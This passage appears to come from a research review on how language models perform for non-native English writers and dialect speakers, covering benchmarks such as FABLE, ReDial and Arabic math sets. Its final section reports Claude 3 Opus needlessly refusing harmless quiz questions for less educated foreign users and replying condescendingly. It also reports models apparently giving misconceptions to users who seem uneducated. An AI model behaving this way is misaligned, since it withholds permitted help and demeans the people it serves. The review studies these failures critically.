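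2. Qwen3-32B translated each prompt into English up to 14 times, following instructions about proficiency in five dimensions. Ten translations had randomly chosen levels from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) in each dimension, and four had the same level in all of them.
3. Automatic checks removed faulty output, leaving 190,911 English prompts.
4. Thirty-four open-weight models answered the same random sample of 5,000 prompts.
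5. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, rated each answer from 1 to 5. As the question, it saw a full, fluent translation of the original request.

The dimensions come from a 1981 rubric for grading learners' essays.

| Dimension | What it covers | What level 1 asks the translator for |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Relevance and development of ideas | Vague, off-topic or insufficient ideas |
| Organization | Order, coherence and paragraphs | Ideas that are hard to follow |
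| Vocabulary | Range and choice of words | Few words, often the wrong ones |
| Language use | Grammar and sentence structure | Errors that often block communication |
| Mechanics | Spelling, punctuation and capitals | Errors throughout |

One translation with level 1 in every dimension begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". It then asks for an email reply of about 120 words that introduces Chinese food and recommends a dish with a reason. The fluent version gives the same details, so here, at least, the translator made the English less fluent without removing information.

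### What carries over into the answer

Zhou and colleagues tested whether models copy a user's errors. They counted the mistakes in the answers with a grammar checker and used linear regression to estimate how much that count changed with each dimension of the prompt while the others stayed constant. Weaker prompts did not consistently lead to more spelling or grammar mistakes, so someone who misspells a request for an email can usually expect a correctly spelled email.

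Higher-level qualities did carry over, and prompts with weaker content, organization or vocabulary received answers that were weaker in the same respects. This matters in writing tasks because users often send the answer to someone else. A job applicant with a limited English vocabulary may ask a chatbot for a letter to avoid sounding limited, but get a plainer letter than a fluent applicant would.

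The evidence for this mirroring is weaker than the scale of the study suggests. It comes from Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, which were not among the 34 models in the main experiment. The researchers rated prompts and answers with the same method, and the regression did not adjust for subject. A complicated subject might therefore raise the vocabulary scores of both the prompt and the answer, even if the model wasn't responding to the user's style. Better grammar and mechanics in the prompt were also associated with lower ratings for the answer, which is not what we would expect from mirroring.

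### How much fluency matters

Zhou and colleagues report that one extra point on a single dimension of the prompt was associated with answers scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher in overall quality. The difference was larger for content and mechanics than for vocabulary and language use. A model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher, so one point on one dimension matches the gain from making the model 1.6 to 4.6 times as large (10^(0.04/0.21) and 10^(0.14/0.21)).

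If a prompt is one point weaker in all four of these dimensions, the regression predicts a loss of 0.26 to 0.46 points, more than the effect of a tenfold difference in model size. This comparison applies only to these ratings of writing, and size may matter more for mathematics or programming.

Organization is missing from this result because it overlapped too much with the other dimensions. Statisticians measure such overlap with the variance inflation factor,

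VIF = 1 / (1 − R²),

where R² is the share of one dimension's variation that the others predict. The factor for organization was above 5, so the other dimensions predicted more than 80 percent of it.

This is surprising if the regression used the levels the researchers assigned. With ten random profiles and four uniform ones for each prompt, the levels of any two dimensions would correlate at about 0.29, and the factor would be only about 1.2. The regression therefore probably used a model's ratings of the finished prompts. In that case, the study loses much of the benefit of assigning levels at random, because highly rated prompts may also differ in what they ask for. The 5,000 prompts are a small random sample of the dataset, so most comparisons are between different requests. People who give more detail may get better answers in any language.

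The regression also controls for answer length. If a vague prompt leads to a short, unhelpful answer, this adjustment removes part of the harm the study is meant to measure.

### Missing information and non-native form

Content is the dimension most likely to measure something other than English. At level 1, the translator has to make the ideas vague, off-topic or insufficient. For example, it might turn the email request into "write reply about Chinese food" and drop the recommended dish. The model would answer the request it received, but the judge would see the full request and mark the answer down for leaving out the dish. Showing the judge a standard version keeps it from reacting to the phrasing, but a model then loses marks for omitting information it never received.

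Zhou and colleagues had people compare 100 translations with the original prompts to check for lost information. The translations scored an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, where 5 means no loss. The correlation between this score and the assigned content level was −0.11, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.09, which rules out a strong tendency for low content levels to remove information. The translator seems to have largely kept the facts even when instructed to be vague.

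That makes bad translation a less likely cause of the content effect, but it doesn't show that language caused the effect. If the translator kept the facts, much of the difference in content ratings may come from how much detail the original Chinese users supplied. A user who writes "write a story" will get a lower content rating than one who describes the characters and plot, however good the English is.

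Separating information from form takes four versions of a request, as in this illustration:

| | All details present | Dish missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Fluent** | Write a 120-word reply that introduces Chinese food and recommends one dish. | Write a 120-word reply that introduces Chinese food. |
| **Non-native** | Please write reply, 120 word, introduce Chinese food, recommend one dish. | Please write reply, 120 word, introduce Chinese food. |

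Suppose answers to the fluent versions score 4.3 when the prompt includes every detail and 3.3 when it omits the dish, and answers to the non-native versions score 4.2 and 3.2. Someone who compared only the complete fluent prompt with the incomplete non-native one would find a gap of 1.1 points and might attribute it to the non-native phrasing. The scores for the other two versions show that 1.0 of the gap comes from the missing detail and 0.1 from the phrasing, so a grammar checker could recover only 0.1 points.

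Non-native phrasing can also remove information, as in "Yesterday called the bank", where the reader can't tell who called. To identify such cases, a fluent reader who hasn't seen the original can list everything the prompt asks for. If the list is complete, any remaining loss in answer quality comes from the phrasing.

Zhou and colleagues tried to hold meaning constant by pairing Chinese prompts that made similar requests and translating the two at different levels. Content, vocabulary and mechanics still had positive effects on answer quality, organization had almost no effect, and better grammar went with worse answers. But the paired requests were only similar, so one could still contain more detail than the other. FABLE has many translations of the same request, which would have allowed a closer match. The comparison also covered only the three models from the mirroring analysis.

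Good grammar is unlikely to make answers worse. If the ratings for grammar, vocabulary and spelling rise and fall together, a regression may overestimate the effect of one and produce a negative coefficient for another. In the main regression, with 34 models, grammar had a small positive coefficient. Its separate effect is probably either small or impossible to measure with this method.

Errors in the ratings add to the uncertainty. On 100 answers, the quality judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the average of two people's scores. Random errors in the judge's scores mostly make estimates less precise, but a consistent preference, such as for formal answers, could distort them. On 656 texts written by learners of known proficiency, the method for rating fluency had a correlation of 0.47 with proficiency. Errors in measuring a cause usually make its effect look smaller, so the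 total effect of fluency could be larger than reported. But they can also cause one dimension's effect to be attributed to another, which makes the ranking of dimensions less trustworthy than the overall association.

All of the requests came from Chinese speakers, and a model wrote the English. A Chinese speaker who struggles with English might ask for something simpler, or write a shorter message, instead of producing a flawed version of the full request. The study also covers only the first answer, and many users would notice a missing dish and ask for it. Zhou and colleagues reply that this takes time and effort. That is reasonable, but it means the harm in such cases is an extra message rather than a permanently worse result.

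### Errors that carry meaning

Grammar had only a small effect in FABLE, but grammatical errors may still be harmful in other cases. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, tested four common types of error: prepositions, verbs, spelling and determiners (words such as "a" and "the"). A program inserted these errors into existing tests in roughly the proportions found in learners' writing, and five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered the tests.

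One of the tests, WinoBias, measures whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to. In "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him", the carpenter is helping, so "him" is the housekeeper. The program turned this into "Trhe carpenter stopped the housekeeper and at help him." Mistral Small, one of the five models, then chose the carpenter in eight of ten attempts, and one of its explanations was that carpenters are typically men. It chose the housekeeper every time when the sentence had the same errors but "her" instead of "him".

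When errors obscure the grammar, models rely more on the more common of the competing readings, as Bayes' rule predicts, so the errors do little damage if that reading is right. At an error rate of 20 percent, the upper end of the typical range for learners' writing, the five models' accuracy fell by an average of 3.1 points when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and 6.4 points when it didn't.

Preposition errors increased reliance on stereotypes most, followed by verb and spelling errors, and determiner errors had the least effect. Error types that interfered more with comprehension also tended to increase bias more, with a correlation of 0.76. Leaving out "the" conspicuously marks a writer as non-native but usually leaves the meaning intact, whereas prepositions express how the parts of a sentence relate. Marcuzzi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the inserted errors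 with learners' own text or ask people whether they looked realistic, and at least one, "And at help him", is not an obvious learner's mistake.

The location of an error also matters. On WinoBias, errors in the sentence containing the pronoun increased bias, but errors confined to the general instructions mostly did not. The instructions were the same for every question and contained nothing that could favor one answer over the other.

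Errors in a prompt's instructions can lower answer quality. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* reports an experiment in which six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, translated text with simulated errors in the instructions but not in the text itself. Misspellings ("Tranzlate dhiss") lowered the scores more reliably than simplified phrasing ("Make this text in..."). The models mostly still translated well, but they more often added unwanted text or answered in the wrong language. Switching to a different, correctly written instruction changed the scores more than most of the errors did.

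This may also help explain why mechanics matter in FABLE. Simple grammar often leaves the key words of a request intact, but misspelling can make them unrecognizable. In the pronoun test, the answer depends on sentence structure, so a wrong preposition can do more harm than a misspelled word.

It's unclear how far these findings apply to the strongest current models. Reusens and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, and the largest model in FABLE has 70 billion parameters.

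## Reasoning and comprehension in dialects written by their speakers

Dialect speakers have rewritten or translated several benchmarks into their dialects, and researchers have tested models from 2026 on some of them. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on reasoning problems drops by about 3 percentage points when they are written in African American English. In Arabic, GPT-5.4 does about as well on arithmetic problems in three of five dialects as in the formal standard, but scores 4 to 6 points lower in the other two. Models do far worse on German dialects, which people rarely write, though those tests mostly cover single words.

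### Building ReDial

*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReDial, a set of 1,216 reasoning problems, each in both standard English and African American English. The researchers took problems from seven existing benchmarks and hired 13 speakers of the dialect to rewrite them. The speakers had to make each problem sound natural while keeping its numbers, units, names and other vital information, but they could add fillers. Those who rewrote the programming problems had a background in computer science.

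A different speaker then checked and edited each rewrite for naturalness, and people who don't speak the dialect checked that it kept the essential information. GPT-4o then compared each rewrite with its original three times. If it rejected a rewrite all three times, people inspected that rewrite again, and faulty ones went back to the speakers. These checks are thorough, but none required anyone to solve a rewritten problem without seeing the original.

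One of the arithmetic problems is about a school trip:

| Standard | Dialect | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| John is raising money | John been raisin' money | "Been" without "has" |
| He has applied for help | He done ask the school fo' help | "Done" marks a completed action; no "-ed" |
| which has decided to cover half | they gon' be coverin' half | "Gon'" for the future, without "are" |
| How much money is John missing | How much money John be missin' | Statement word order; "be" for "is" |
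| if he has $50 and the trip costs $300 | if he got $50, and the trip cost $300 | "Got" for "has"; no "-s" on "cost" |

The answer is $100 in both versions, whether or not the "been" is stressed. The habitual "be" in the question is odd, because the problem is about a single shortfall. Whoever rewrote the problem may have added it to make the sentence look more like dialect.

Some of ReDial's rewrites change more than grammar. One programming problem gains the opening "Aight, Listen" and several explanatory remarks. An instruction to "encode" the answer between two tags becomes one to "wrap" it up in them. ReDial has no third version in casual standard English, so it can't separate the effect of dialect from that of informality and extra words.

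At least one rewrite seems to have introduced an error into the problem. In the dialect version, a man sells 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday, and on Sunday he sells "15 more boxes of apple pie". GPT-4o took this to mean 15 more than on Saturday, which is the natural reading, then noticed the contradiction and got stuck. Lin and colleagues present this reading as an example of bad reasoning, so the original problem evidently meant that he sold 15 boxes on Sunday.

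### Results from 2024

Lin and colleagues tested 13 models in late 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The table gives the average percentage solved when the prompt contained only the problem. (The paper's main tables swap the labels for logic and mathematics, so the labels here follow its appendix.)

| Task | Problems | Standard | Dialect | Drop |
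|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 314 | 63.2 | 56.3 | 6.9 |
| Mathematics | 300 | 76.8 | 70.6 | 6.2 |
| Logic | 362 | 62.2 | 56.4 | 5.8 |
| Planning | 240 | 30.2 | 21.2 | 9.0 |
| All | 1,216 | 59.7 | 52.9 | 6.8 |

Every model did worse in dialect overall, and the difference was statistically significant for all but Llama-3-8B. The drop was small for o1-preview, from 89.2 to 86.6 percent, and largest for GPT-4o, from 83.2 to 71.6.

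Planning problems account for about four fifths of GPT-4o's drop. Each problem lists steps with their durations and any required order, and the model must find the shortest possible total time. In one about a fishing trip, the correct answer is 80 minutes because buying the rod and buying the bait can happen at the same time. Counting them one after the other gives 85. GPT-4o solved 78.3 percent of the planning problems in standard English and 31.2 percent in dialect.

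With an added instruction to think step by step, the scores became 76.2 and 66.2 percent. The instruction didn't help on the standard versions, so GPT-4o was probably already working through those step by step. On the dialect versions it may often have answered immediately, which makes errors much more likely on such problems. In later tests by Yang, GPT-5.5 solved 96.4 percent of the standard planning problems with step-by-step reasoning and 17.3 percent without it. GPT-4o may therefore have understood the dialect problems but lost much of its accuracy by answering without working through them.

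A similar effect could explain a result in the opposite direction. Llama-3.1-70B solved 68.0 percent of the problems from GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark, in standard English and 92.0 percent in dialect. Dialect alone seems unlikely to make arithmetic so much easier.

Asking models to reason step by step generally did not close the gap between their scores on dialect and standard English problems. Across the 12 models that Lin and colleagues tested with and without this instruction, the average gap was 7.0 points with it and 7.2 without it. They also asked models to restate each problem in standard English before solving it. This generally raised scores on both versions, but models still scored lower on dialect problems they had restated than on standard English problems they had not, and the answers took more tokens.

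Part of the loss on the programming problems comes from a formatting rule. The automatic tests require a function named "python_function", so a correct solution with any other name fails. Lin and colleagues report that GPT-4o read "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement and missed the instruction about the name. This misunderstanding would matter to a programmer who needed that name, but it is not evidence about the model's ability to solve the problem.

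To test whether dialect is simply harder for models to read, the researchers added errors to the standard problems until they were as hard for models to predict as the dialect ones. The larger models tested, Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium, still scored higher on the standard problems with errors than on the dialect problems. Adding dialect grammar with Multi-VALUE's rules also lowered scores less than the speakers' rewrites did, except for the small Phi-3-Mini.

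Lin and colleagues conclude that the dialect's conversational phrasing matters as well as its grammar. They found that the words and symbols that best distinguish the two versions include "up", "gon" and "gotta". The absolute correlation between how often these appear in a problem and GPT-4o's loss was 0.32, compared with 0.26 for a list of 12 well-known dialect markers. However, "up" occurs in phrases such as "wrap it up", so this result may partly reflect the rewritten formatting instructions.

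### ReDial on newer models

Yang rebuilt ReDial in 2026 and tested eight models on it, the strongest being GPT-5.5. The new version has 1,200 problems. Yang removed duplicates and repaired several broken questions, including one that asked for a number in the "newman conway python_function" because an automatic replacement had overwritten the word "sequence". A program now adds the instructions to the programming problems, so a speaker's rewording of the instructions can't affect the score.

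With step-by-step reasoning, all eight models did worse in dialect, by 1.5 to 5.7 points. Models lost less, a point or two, on most of Trans-EnV's machine-rewritten dialects. GPT-5.5 fell from 91.1 to 88.0 percent, a net loss of 37 problems. Because it makes few errors, this small drop raised its error rate by about a third, from 8.9 to 12.0 percent. Reasoning again did not narrow the gap, which averaged 3.5 points with it and 3.3 without.

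The average gap is about half what Lin and colleagues found, but the two sets of models and problems differ too much to show a trend. The best models show no sign of progress, since o1-preview lost 2.6 points in 2024 and GPT-5.5 lost 3.1.

As with Trans-EnV, damaged problems may explain part of what remains. Many of the corrections Yang lists restore or tidy the standard versions, so the set may still contain some faulty dialect versions.

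### Arabic dialects

Modern Standard Arabic is the language of textbooks and formal writing across the Arab world, but people grow up speaking a dialect, and teachers often use dialect to explain mathematics. The dialects differ from the standard much more than African American English does from standard English.

According to the survey *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (2025), the AraDiCE benchmark used machine translation to produce Levantine and Egyptian versions of existing tests. Other benchmarks use human translators. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) contains 3,000 exam questions translated by hand into five dialects, and reports large differences in performance between dialects for 19 open models with up to 13 billion parameters.

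The best evidence on newer models comes from *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues, 2026). Professional translators translated 250 arithmetic problems from English into Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects. Each variety had a translator and a reviewer, and other native speakers then checked the result. The table shows the percentage of problems that six of the 11 models solved.

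| Model | Standard | Egyptian | Jordanian | Emirati | Saudi | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 76.8 | 62.0 | 38.8 |
| Atlas-Chat-9B | 66.0 | 55.2 | 61.6 | 62.4 | 56.4 | 58.4 |
| Gemma4-4B | 84.4 | 80.0 | 82.8 | 85.6 | 75.2 | 66.4 |
| Gemma4-26B | 85.6 | 88.0 | 90.8 | 91.6 | 78.4 | 80.4 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 85.6 | 84.4 |

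The three strongest models all did better in Jordanian and Emirati than in Modern Standard Arabic. For GPT-5.4, the Jordanian advantage is only 8 problems out of 250, so it could be chance. It could also come from translation errors in the Modern Standard Arabic version. The native speakers had to correct 49.6 percent of those translations, mostly because translators had misread English expressions for mathematical relationships, and any errors they missed would lower the score. Still, these models clearly have no general difficulty with problems in dialect.

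The Moroccan and Saudi losses follow different patterns. In Moroccan, the gap to the standard shrinks from 37 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 5 to 7 points for the three strongest models. This would be expected if weaker models lacked the vocabulary. In a problem about an egg farm, the Moroccan version uses "firma" for "farm" and "simana" for "week", both borrowed from European languages, while the other dialects use the standard Arabic words. A model must recognize "simana" to determine that the daily sales should be multiplied by seven.

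In Saudi, the gap narrows much less, from 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 7 for Gemma4-26B and 8 for Qwen-3.6. Both stronger models do slightly worse in Saudi than in Moroccan. As with Trans-EnV's arithmetic problems, this points to faulty questions. The native speakers corrected only 4.0 percent of the Saudi translations. The translations may have been unusually good, or the speakers may have checked them less strictly.

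Abo Mokh and colleagues also made a second version of every problem with local names, places, currencies and numerals, so an Egyptian problem might be about pounds in Cairo. Average accuracy across all models and varieties fell from 65.5 to 63.4 percent. GPT-5.4 did not lose accuracy, scoring 89.1 percent before the change and 89.7 after. Changing a problem's setting can therefore lower the accuracy of weaker models, and a study might mistake that loss for an effect of dialect.

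### German dialects

Most German dialects are spoken far more than written, so developers have little text to train models on. Major multilingual benchmarks also leave them out. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), whose title is South Tyrolean for "Do you understand me?", notes that Bavarian is missing from several of the best-known benchmarks despite having about 15 million speakers. Several chatbots answered yes to the title question, but their answers are weak evidence that they understand the dialect.

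More demanding tests concern vocabulary. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) uses a dictionary of the Mainz dialect to test whether open models can explain dialect words in standard German and, in a separate task, produce the dialect word from its explanation. It reports an average accuracy of 4.24 percent and a best result of 6.27 percent, from Llama-3.3-70B.

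In *Make Every Letter Count* (Litschko, Blaschke and colleagues, 2025), nine models classified a Bavarian word as a translation of a German word, an inflected form of that translation, or unrelated. The correct answers come from 100,000 word pairs that people labeled. Bavarian has no standard spelling, and the models had trouble with the resulting spelling variants.

These scores are not comparable with those from ReDial or the Arabic problems. A reader can often guess an unknown word in a message from the rest of the sentence, but a word on its own gives no context. A model can also score well on arithmetic despite gaps in vocabulary, because arithmetic problems use few unusual words.

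### Understanding a dialect and writing it

A model can solve problems in a dialect without being able to write it, so *DiaLLM* tests the two abilities separately. It uses benchmarks for dialect input. For output, native or near-native speakers blindly compare replies to 25 casual prompts. *AL-QASIDA* (2024) aims to define proficiency in dialectal Arabic for language models, and covers identifying, understanding, writing and translating a dialect.

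Writing Bavarian can be hard for models. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) asked several models for one sentence in Bavarian to help choose one for generating test material. GPT-4o-mini and EuroLLM-9B wrote natural Bavarian, Gemma-2 wrote something that only resembled it, and most of the other free models wrote gibberish. One sentence per model is a small test, but a model that can't write a single plausible sentence probably can't hold a conversation in the dialect.

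Models harm more users by failing to understand a dialect than by failing to write it. Someone who asks in dialect whether a jacket is washable needs the right answer, and a reply in standard English may be fine. Oh and colleagues criticize earlier work for assuming that the dialect features speakers use are also appropriate in a model's replies.

Changing dialect to standard English matters more when a model edits or continues someone's own text, because the change replaces the writer's voice. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful, and other work in which they wanted to choose when a model uses the dialect. A benchmark that only checks whether answers are correct can't detect this problem.

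### What predicts the loss

A dialect's distance from the standard language explains some of the results. Moroccan is usually considered the furthest of the five Arabic dialects from standard Arabic, and it caused the largest losses in most models. But GPT-5.5 lost 3 points on African American English, which is close to standard English, while GPT-5.4 lost nothing on Jordanian and Emirati, which are much further from standard Arabic.

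The amount of dialect text in training seems to matter more than a dialect's distance from the standard variety. Atlas-Chat's developers trained it specifically for Moroccan Arabic. Atlas-Chat-9B scored 10 points below Qwen2.5-7B in Modern Standard Arabic but 20 points above it in Moroccan, so the distance between the varieties can't be the whole cause of Qwen's drop in Moroccan. The two models differ in other ways, but it is hard to think of another reason for such a large reversal.

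Dialects without a standard spelling usually also have little written text, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The text that exists is split among many spellings of each word. Litschko's team show that spelling makes word recognition harder in Bavarian. In ReDial, however, speakers' rewrites lowered larger models' performance more than random errors did, so unusual spelling can't explain the whole loss there.

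The type of reasoning makes little difference to the average drop in dialect. With step-by-step reasoning, the eight models Yang tested dropped by an average of 3.0 points on planning, 3.3 on programming, 3.8 on logic and 4.2 on mathematics. Individual models varied more. On planning problems, Qwen-3-8B did 5.8 points better in dialect, and Llama-3-70B did 11.1 points worse.

Broader collections also show that results for one dialect don't reliably predict results for another. Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024) gathered tests for 281 language varieties in *DIALECTBENCH* and found gaps between standard and non-standard ones, but most of the ten tasks are traditional ones such as labeling parts of speech. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) describes a 2023 comparison of dialects in 13 languages, which found a gap that varied greatly from dialect to dialect.

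## When phrasing signals who is asking

A model can understand a request and still answer it differently because of what it infers about the writer. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus refused about 11 percent of quiz questions that followed a biography describing the user as a foreigner with little schooling, compared with 3.6 percent of the same questions without a biography. There is less evidence that dialect or learner English alone has the same effect, and the best-known study of that question used dialect data with serious flaws.

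### Separating comprehension from inference

A model may score lower on dialect prompts because it misreads them or because it treats their writers differently, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. A researcher can test for the second cause by keeping a question's wording fixed and stating who is asking. Any change in the answer then can't come from misreading the phrasing. The researcher can also change the wording and test comprehension separately, such as by asking the model to restate the request in standard English or, with speech, to transcribe it. If the restatement is right but the answer gets worse, misunderstanding is an unlikely cause.

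The effect of stating an identity doesn't equal the effect of phrasing, because phrasing only makes an identity more likely. With s for the speaker and x for the text, as before, a model's accuracy on a question can be written as an average over the people who might have sent it:

accuracy(x) = Σ P(s | x) · accuracy(x, s)

Suppose a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly for native speakers and 80 percent for learners. If non-native phrasing raises the model's estimate that the user is a learner from 20 to 60 percent, its accuracy falls from 88 to 84 percent. Stating that the user is a learner would lower it to 80 percent. Models don't calculate this explicitly, and the formula assumes that they respond to a guess as they would to a statement, which isn't always true. Yang probed their hidden states and showed that they have the information to make such a guess.

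### Biographies before quiz questions

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed short first-person biographies before multiple-choice questions, 817 from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-8B with and without the biographies, and counted a reply that chose none of the options as a refusal.

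Claude refused 10.9 percent of the questions for less educated foreign users. It refused between 3.0 and 3.8 percent for the other groups, so neither a foreign background nor less education raised the rate by itself. GPT-4 refused less than 0.2 percent of the questions for every group, and Llama refused at most 2 percent.

One multiple-choice question was about which type of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do. Claude answered "nuclear" when the prompt included no user biography. When the biography described a less educated Russian, Claude replied that it wasn't comfortable discussing bombs and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. It also declined to tell a less educated user on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs. These refusals protected nobody, since the right answer was already among the options in the prompt.

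The tone of the refusals changed too. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read them and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.7 percent of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1 percent of those to highly educated users. In one reply, Claude declined because the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

Some of the other replies look more like role-play. One begins with the stage direction "\*speaks in simple, broken English\*" and says that people in "my village" don't worry about money matters like inflation. The prompt was a first-person biography followed directly by a question, so Claude may have treated the biography as a part to play. A real user would probably be insulted whether or not Claude was role-playing, but someone who just writes in learner English hasn't given the model a character to imitate.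 The refusal count may also include some answers, because one of the condescending replies printed in the paper correctly answers "A bar graph, Alexei. Bar graph is right answer".

The questions stayed the same, but the biographies differed in both their phrasing and the facts they gave. The Russian villager writes "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" and a Texan with little schooling writes that "my talkin' ain't always proper". A language model wrote most of these biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that they are caricatures. When Claude treats the villager worse than a Harvard neuroscientist, the cause could be his schooling, his nationality or his English.

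A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix avoids much of this problem. It uses pairs of biographies with very similar language and identical hobbies that differ only in level of education. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Biography | Claude, SciQ | Claude, TruthfulQA | GPT-4, SciQ | Llama, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 78.2 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, highly educated | 94.1 | 76.5 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
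| American, less educated | 91.7 | 74.1 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8 | 77.4 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

On SciQ, Claude scored 2.4 points lower for the less educated American than for the more educated one. For the Iranians, the gap was 25.5 points. If the effects of education and nationality were additive, Claude would have scored about 92 percent for the less educated Iranian instead of 69. Some of the gap comes from questions Claude declined to answer, since refusals count as failures. But the gap is hard to attribute to comprehension, because the questions were identical and the biographies in each pair were worded almost alike.

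The other two models' results don't fit the paper's conclusion that all three underperform for less educated and foreign users. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this experiment. Llama did worse on SciQ with every biography than with none, even the highly educated American's, and its TruthfulQA score rose from 44.1 percent with no biography to 50.1 percent with the less educated Iranian's. Llama seems to have reacted to the presence of any biography, or to details of the text unrelated to education.

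Poole-Dayan and her co-authors suggest that preference training is partly responsible. People who don't know a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model could learn to give misconceptions to users who seem uneducated. In TruthfulQA, GPT-4 and Llama did significantly worse for less educated users only on the questions designed to trip models up, which fits this explanation. Claude did not show this pattern. Its refusals better fit another of their suggestions, that training discourages a model from answering people it might misinform. The researchers did not train any models to test these explanations.

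The paper appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in January 2026, according to the MIT News article *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*. The models studied date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The question now matters more in practice because assistants such as ChatGPT can store facts about their users between conversations, so a model may have a description of the user even when the latest message contains only a question.

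### Labeling the user as a native or non-native speaker

The 2024 version of the study by Reusens and colleagues combines the two tests, using prompts that native and non-native speakers actually wrote. They added an instruction telling the model to respond as if to a native or a non-native speaker, and ran this once with correct labels and once with the labels swapped.

Swapping the labels makes it possible to estimate the two effects separately. Let a be the advantage that native speakers get from their prompts, and b the advantage that any user gets from being labeled native. If the effects add up,

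gap with correct labels = a + b

gap with swapped labels = a − b

so a is half the sum of the two gaps and b is half the difference. If native speakers were 3 points ahead with correct labels and 1 point behind with swapped ones, their prompts would account for 1 point and the label for 2. (These numbers are invented.)

On the classification tasks with an objectively right answer, three of the five models did significantly better for native speakers when the prompt didn't label the writer as native or non-native. With correct labels, all five did. With swapped labels, only GPT-4o and Qwen still did, so for those two the prompts seem to matter more than the label. Claude 3 Sonnet was the most sensitive to the label. The native and non-native speakers' prompts differed in content as well as in English, so the performance gap reflects more than phrasing.

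Instructing a model to respond as if to a non-native speaker may exaggerate the effect of identity, because the model may take the instruction as a request to simplify or as a hint that the prompt contains mistakes. Reusens and colleagues also had the models guess whether the writer was a native speaker before answering, and report that recognizing a non-native speaker lowered the quality of the answers further. This is closer to ordinary use because the model infers the identity from the text. But ordinary users don't ask the model to guess their background first, and the model may give its guess more weight after writing it down.

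Stating a writer's identity can also change what a model comments on. Fox News' *Study finds more AI praise for Black students, softer treatment of females* describes an experiment in which Tan, Phalen and Demszky at Stanford University gave four models 600 persuasive essays by eighth graders, then resubmitted them with labels describing the writer. The models made more grammar corrections when the label said the writer was an English learner, and commented more often on argument and evidence when the label was "White".

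The essays were the same, so the extra grammar corrections don't reflect extra mistakes. They could still be useful to someone learning English, but a learner whose argument is weak needs to hear about that too. The researchers told Fox News that good teaching often responds to a student's needs, and that they were concerned about praise replacing substantive criticism.

### Matched guise probing

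Psychologists have long studied how phrasing and accent affect judgments of a speaker. Lambert and colleagues introduced the matched guise experiment in 1960, in which listeners hear the same person speaking in two languages or dialects and rate what they take to be two people. In 1999, Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh applied the idea to housing by having a man who spoke three dialects telephone the same landlords in each. In mostly white areas, he got far fewer appointments when he used African American or Chicano English than with standard English.

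Hofmann and colleagues adapted the method to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (a version appeared in *Nature* in 2024). They gave models, including GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a tweet in African American English or its "translation" into standard English, and measured how likely each model was to describe the writer with various adjectives. They also asked about jobs and criminal sentences. According to Harvey and colleagues' summary, the models linked the dialect to negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and criminality.

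When the prompt named the writer's race instead, the associations were more favorable. Training on human feedback widened this difference, probably because it taught models to avoid openly racist statements without changing their associations with dialect. A company that tests its chatbot only by stating users' race could therefore miss a problem that appears when users write in dialect. Among the Stanford essays, the models likewise gave more praise to those labeled as the work of Black students.

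Harvey and colleagues argue that the paired tweets are unsuitable for this purpose. The crowdworkers who translated the tweets into standard English also made them more formal and often removed swear words. Some translations change the message. In one pair, the original tells men to "die real slow", while the translation remarks on their low tolerance for pain and ends with "What do you think?" A model that judges the original's writer to be more aggressive may be reacting to the threat, and a person who had never heard of the dialect would probably judge the writer the same way.

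Profanity alone is unlikely to explain the whole result. Harvey and colleagues found that translation removed swear words in only a little over 10 percent of the pairs. Those pairs would need an effect almost ten times the average to produce the entire average difference. A researcher could check this by excluding those pairs. Formality is harder to remove because the crowdworkers' instructions called for it throughout.

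Hofmann and colleagues' experiment with inserted dialect features, described earlier, provides a better control. It added grammatical features to sentences without changing anything else, such as swearing or punctuation, and sentences with more features still produced stronger stereotypes. So grammar probably contributes, but we can't tell from the tweets how much of the overall effect is due to it.

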